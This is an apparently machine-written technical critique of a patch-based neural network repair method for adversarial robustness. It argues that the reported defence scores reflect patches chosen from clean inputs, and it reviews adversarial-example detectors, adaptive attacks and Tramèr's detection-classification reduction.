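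If the patches are linear, a developer who uses every matching patch can merge them, so F needs only one patch per class outside the balls. The rule is then equivalent to the per-label indicator of the 2024 version and has the same weakness, since an attack that changes N's prediction also changes which patch is applied.

### Scores equal to clean accuracy

The defense generalization success rate (DGSR) is the share of test inputs around which a new attack fails. With small patches, it was 93.4% on VGG19, 88.3% on ResNet-18, and 64.4% and 68.2% on the two Tiny ImageNet networks. Each figure equals the network's accuracy on clean images, and none changes with the number of repaired balls or the radius.

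By contrast, a network that had learned to resist attacks would normally score lower at a larger radius and higher with more training pictures. The larger radius gives an attacker more options, because every input within 4/255 of a picture is also within 8/255 of it. TRADES improved with more pictures on the convolutional MNIST network at r = 0.1, where its DGSR rose from 44.9% with 50 balls to 53.3% with 200 and 67.8% with 1,000. The last run took 80 seconds and lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. At r = 0.3, TRADES scored zero.

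The CIFAR-10 scores are also implausibly high for a robust classifier. VGG19 with 50 linear patches appears to withstand attacks on 93.4% of test images at 8/255, while the best adversarially trained network reaches 74.97%.

The match with clean accuracy suggests that the experiments used a slightly different measure from the published definition. That definition accepts N's answer for the clean picture even if it is wrong, so a network whose answer never changed would score 100%. Counting only pictures that kept their correct label, as AutoAttack's usual measure of robust accuracy does, would explain the score of 93.4%.

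One result in the 2024 version hints at how the rule works. With 50 balls at 4/255, VGG19 scored 83.6%, which is 9.8 points below its clean accuracy, although it reached 93.4% in every other setting. If the list happened to contain no picture from one of the ten classes, test pictures from that class would have received no patches and remained vulnerable, which would cost nine or ten points. A random list of 50 would miss a class about one time in 20. (The 2025 revision gives 93.4% for this setting too.)

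Unpatched classes should be much more common with Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A list of 50 balls leaves at least 150 classes without a patch, and a random list of 500 would miss about 16. The published rule alone can't explain a DGSR equal to clean accuracy with lists that short. The program may have had a fallback for unpatched classes, or the tests may have used longer or more balanced lists.

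### Patches chosen before the attack

The scores depend on when the program chooses the patches. In the evaluation, it chooses them from the clean test picture x and keeps them for every input in B(x, r). AutoAttack searches the ball but cannot change which patches run. Chi and colleagues write that "our defense is constructed before adversarial attacks".

A deployed classifier usually receives only the altered picture. To choose patches as the evaluation does, it would also need N's prediction for the clean picture, which is correct for 93.4% of the VGG19 test pictures. In those cases, the program has already computed the correct answer before the attack begins, and the patches only have to add enough to that class's score to keep it the highest.

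This explains why neither the radius nor the number of balls matters. At r = 0.5, an attacker could turn every MNIST digit into the same uniform grey square, and no classifier given only that square could classify much more than a tenth of the digits correctly. Yet the big MNIST network would still score about 97% if the patches were chosen beforehand and the bonus for the predicted class were large enough.

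Fixing the patches in this way also means that F is no longer a function of its input. Take the two-score network from the patch-training example, with

N₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and N₂ = x₁ + x₂

The clean input (0.6, 0.2) belongs to class 1, with scores of 1.0 and 0.8. The clean input (0.4, 0.4) belongs to class 2, with scores of 0.4 and 0.8. An attacker who can change each value by 0.1 can turn either into (0.5, 0.3), where the scores are 0.7 and 0.8.

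Suppose the developer has repaired one ball of each class elsewhere, and each patch adds 0.3 to the score of its own class. If the attacker started from (0.6, 0.2), the evaluation uses the class 1 patch, which makes the scores 1.0 and 0.8, so the answer is class 1. If the attacker started from (0.4, 0.4), the evaluation uses the class 2 patch, which makes the scores 0.7 and 1.1, so the answer is class 2. Both answers count as correct, although the network received the same two numbers each time and a real classifier would have to choose one answer.

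DGSR still measures whether the patches are strong enough to keep the network's prediction at a supplied label. Small patches nearly always are, but the large patches on ResNet-18 often fail, with scores as low as 60.0%.

### Patches chosen from the input received

If F chooses its patches based on whatever input it receives, a patch can reinforce an attacker's error. At (0.5, 0.3), for example, N predicts class 2, so F runs the class 2 patch and the scores become 0.7 and 1.1. If the clean input was (0.6, 0.2), class 2 is the wrong answer, and the patch has increased its lead from 0.1 to 0.4.

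The same thing happens in general. Let x be an input outside every repaired ball, c the class that N predicts for it, and S the set of patches that the rule selects, all with label c. For any other class k,

F_c(x) − F_k(x) = (N_c(x) − N_k(x)) + sum over j in S of (P_j,c(x) − P_j,k(x))

Here P_j,c is the amount patch j adds to the score of class c. The first bracket is positive because N ranks c first. If every patch favours its own label at x, no term in the sum is negative. F therefore also predicts c, and agrees with N at every input outside the balls.

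This preserves N's clean accuracy, which fits the drawdown of 0.0 that Chi and colleagues report for patches in every setting. It also preserves N's vulnerability. An attacker can ignore the patches, run PGD on N alone and submit the result, which F will also misclassify unless it falls inside a repaired ball. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have almost no resistance to such attacks.

The argument holds only if each patch favours its own label. A constant bonus always does, and a linear patch trained on features very probably does. A patch with hidden layers may favour another class outside its own ball. F could then differ from N and would sometimes correct an error, but only by luck, because the patch was not trained to detect N's errors on new pictures.

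A developer can easily check this by attacking N, saving the altered pictures and running them through F, with patches chosen again for each picture. If the argument is right, F will misclassify nearly all of them.

A better rule for choosing patches would have to find the correct label from an altered picture, and any program that does this reliably is already a robust classifier. If the developer used the best adversarially trained network to choose the label, it would choose correctly for about three quarters of the pictures under attack, so strong patches would also give the right answer for about three quarters. The developer could get the same result by using that network's answer directly.

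### Detecting the attack and recovering the label

Chi and colleagues address this problem only for adversarial inputs, which they propose to detect by sampling, recovering the correct class "with a high probability". They place errors that N makes for other reasons, such as biased training data, overfitting or a backdoor, outside the scope of their work. In those cases the allocation rule adds patches for the wrong class, so the error remains.

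The method they cite for the first group is a detector that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*. It rests on the observation that small random changes to a network alter its answers for adversarial inputs more often than for normal ones. The detector works as follows:

1. Make many slightly damaged copies of the network, called mutants. The most successful kind of damage multiplies the weights of a few randomly chosen neurons by −1. On the CIFAR-10 network, this affected about 40 of 7,914 neurons.
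2. Discard any mutant with less than 90% of the original network's test accuracy.
3. Run the input through one mutant after another and count how often the answer differs from the original network's.
4. Stop as soon as a statistical test can decide whether the share of changed answers is above a threshold. If it is, flag the input.

On CIFAR-10, mutants changed the answer for normal pictures 5% of the time on average, compared with 28% for pictures altered by FGSM and 48% for those altered by DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The detector flagged 90.6% of adversarial inputs, using about 86 mutants on average, but it also flagged 26% of normal pictures. On MNIST, it flagged 96.4% of adversarial inputs and 10.3% of normal ones.

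A false alarm rate of 26% makes the detector hard to use when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 pictures are adversarial, it flags about 91 of them along with nearly 26,000 normal pictures, so only one alarm in 286 is real. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more attacks through. Each decision also takes dozens of extra passes through a network.

Detection doesn't supply the correct label either. Wang and colleagues propose that a system reject a flagged input or check it further. A majority vote among the mutants would usually keep the wrong label, because for FGSM pictures on CIFAR-10 about 72% of the mutants give the same wrong label as the original network. A developer could instead exclude that label and take the mutants' next most common one. This might often be right for an adversarial picture, but it would mislabel every flagged clean picture that the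 network had classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 network classified 90.5% of test pictures correctly, and 26% of those were flagged, so this method would lower clean accuracy by about 23 percentage points, less any gain on pictures that the network had misclassified.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on five kinds of attack, which targeted the classifier but not the detector. They say it succeeds because most attacks search for a small change, which leaves the altered picture close to the boundary between two classes, where damaging the network easily changes its answer. But an attacker who can make any change within a fixed radius doesn't have to stop near the boundary. PGD raises the loss as far as it can within that radius, which tends to move the picture well past the boundary.

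An adaptive attack goes further and includes the defence in its search. If L is the classifier's loss and D is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker looks for an input in the ball that maximises

L(x′) − λ·D(x′)

where λ sets how much weight to give to staying undetected. Against mutation testing, an attacker with a copy of the network could make some mutants and attack all of them together with the original, aiming for the same wrong class in each. The defender's mutants would differ from the attacker's, but they come from the same random process, so an input that fools most of one set would probably fool most of the other.

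Such attacks have been documented since 2017, when *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* bypassed all ten detection methods it examined. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know which defence was in use. The paper concludes that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial inputs are not intrinsic to them.

Tramèr (2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a detector classifies a clean picture x correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either gives the right class or rejects the input. Then the following procedure classifies every altered version within ε/2 correctly:

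1. Run the detector on the altered picture x̂. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the class it gives there.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must give it the right class. Robust detection at 8/255 therefore implies robust classification at 4/255, although the search would take far too long in practice.

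Tramèr used the theorem to test published claims about 14 detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector's results implied at least 96% accuracy under attack at 2/255, while the best classifier reached 85%. Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

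This is strong evidence against those claims, but it doesn't prove that detection must fail, because the implied classifier is allowed unlimited computing time, which might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts that it would, because robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computation. Certified results agree with the theorem. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, close to the 39% that a certified classifier reached at 4/255.

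By the same test, the claim Wang and colleagues make for their detector is plausible, but mainly because the detector rejects so many normal pictures. Tramèr adds up the false alarms (26% on CIFAR-10), the missed attacks (9.4%) and the classifier's ordinary errors (9.5%), which leaves about 55%. For FGSM changes of 0.03, or nearly 8/255, this implies a classifier with 55% accuracy at about 4/255, well below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best network of 2021 trained without extra data. The calculation is rough because the figure for missed attacks is an average over several kinds of attack. To reach its published DGSR of 93.4% in deployment, PatchPro would need a far better detector, one that could detect almost every attack, rarely reject a clean picture and also identify the correct class, all at the full 8/255.

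More recent work gives little reason to expect such a detector soon. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have often bypassed detectors that looked reliable, and tests its method with attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector can fail once an attacker includes the detector's score in the search, and recommends attacking every detector directly.

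Results vary more for adversarial stickers, which can change the pixels in a small area of a picture by any amount. (These papers call the stickers "patches", but they are unrelated to patch modules.) *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD remained robust. A defence that uses a random diffusion model also held up comparatively well, because the randomness made the attack harder to train. That may reflect the difficulty of finding a successful attack as much as real robustness, and Tramèr notes that defences based on randomness are notoriously hard to evaluate.

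An attacker may have to accept a weaker attack to avoid detection. In *SpaNN* (2025), stickers trained to evade the paper's own detector became less effective at fooling the object detector. The same stickers also reduced the detection rates of two earlier methods, Jedi and Themis, well below their published rates for adaptive attacks, although the stickers had not been optimised against either method.

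The most favourable recent result concerns attackers who can only send queries and see the answers. They need many similar queries to find an adversarial input, and a stateful detector looks for these. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that two standard query attacks never succeeded against its detector on ImageNet, whereas they succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against an earlier detector, after tens of thousands of queries. The adaptive attack OARS produced adversarial inputs, but only by adding a lot of noise. This protection matters for online services that keep their weights secret, but an attacker who has the weights, as in the PatchPro experiments, can run the whole search on another machine and send a single image.

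Detectors can still make attacks harder, and rejecting a suspicious picture is sometimes enough. But the allocation rule requires the correct class, and recovering that from an attacked picture is the problem that adversarial training is meant to solve.

### Where a clean reference exists

In some settings the defender does have a clean version of the picture. Ma and colleagues, for example, consider attacks on predetermined inputs such as particular traffic signs. In such cases, how much a patch helps depends on how closely the new input matches the stored one.

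Replayed attacks are the simplest case. Suppose an altered picture that fools a content filter circulates online, and the operator finds the original. A patch for the ball around the original corrects the circulating file and every other variation within r. It needs only the received input to do this, because the indicator just measures that input's distance to the stored picture. But an attacker can shift the whole picture sideways by one pixel, which changes the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8 levels. The picture is then outside the ball and no longer triggers the patch. Cropping it or saving it with stronger compression can have the same effect.

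A similar difficulty arises with a camera pointed at a fixed sign, even when nobody attacks it. If sensor noise has a standard deviation of two levels, two photographs of an unchanged scene will differ by more than 8 levels in roughly ten of their 3,072 values. Changes in daylight cause much larger differences. The operator could average many photographs to reduce the noise in the stored centre, and use a larger ball to allow for both noise and the attacker's changes. That might work indoors under constant lighting, but a ball in pixel space is unsuitable for a sign seen from a moving car.

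A system may receive a clean picture first and an altered copy later, for instance when a user uploads a picture that then passes through an untrusted channel. If the system can link the copy to the original, it can choose the patches using the original and keep them for the copy, as in Chi and colleagues' evaluation, and the DGSR scores would apply. But the system could also store N's output for the original and return it whenever the copy arrives, which would take less space and couldn't be attacked through the pixels.

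Patches have a clearer use when the reference is probably right but may be out of date. For example, a delivery robot's map might show a stop sign at the next corner. A modest bonus for the expected class can protect against small alterations while still letting the robot notice if someone has replaced the sign, which it could not do if it always answered "stop sign". In the two-score network, a bonus of 0.11 for class 1 protects the ball around (0.6, 0.2). If the input changes to (0.2, 0.6), the scores with the bonus are −0.09 and 0.8, so the network still reports class 2.

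The size of the bonus matters outside the repaired balls, though not inside them. A loose verifier might require a bonus in the hundreds, and the network would then output the expected sign whatever image the camera recorded. A tighter verifier, or a patch trained to make the smallest sufficient correction, would leave the network better able to detect a real change.
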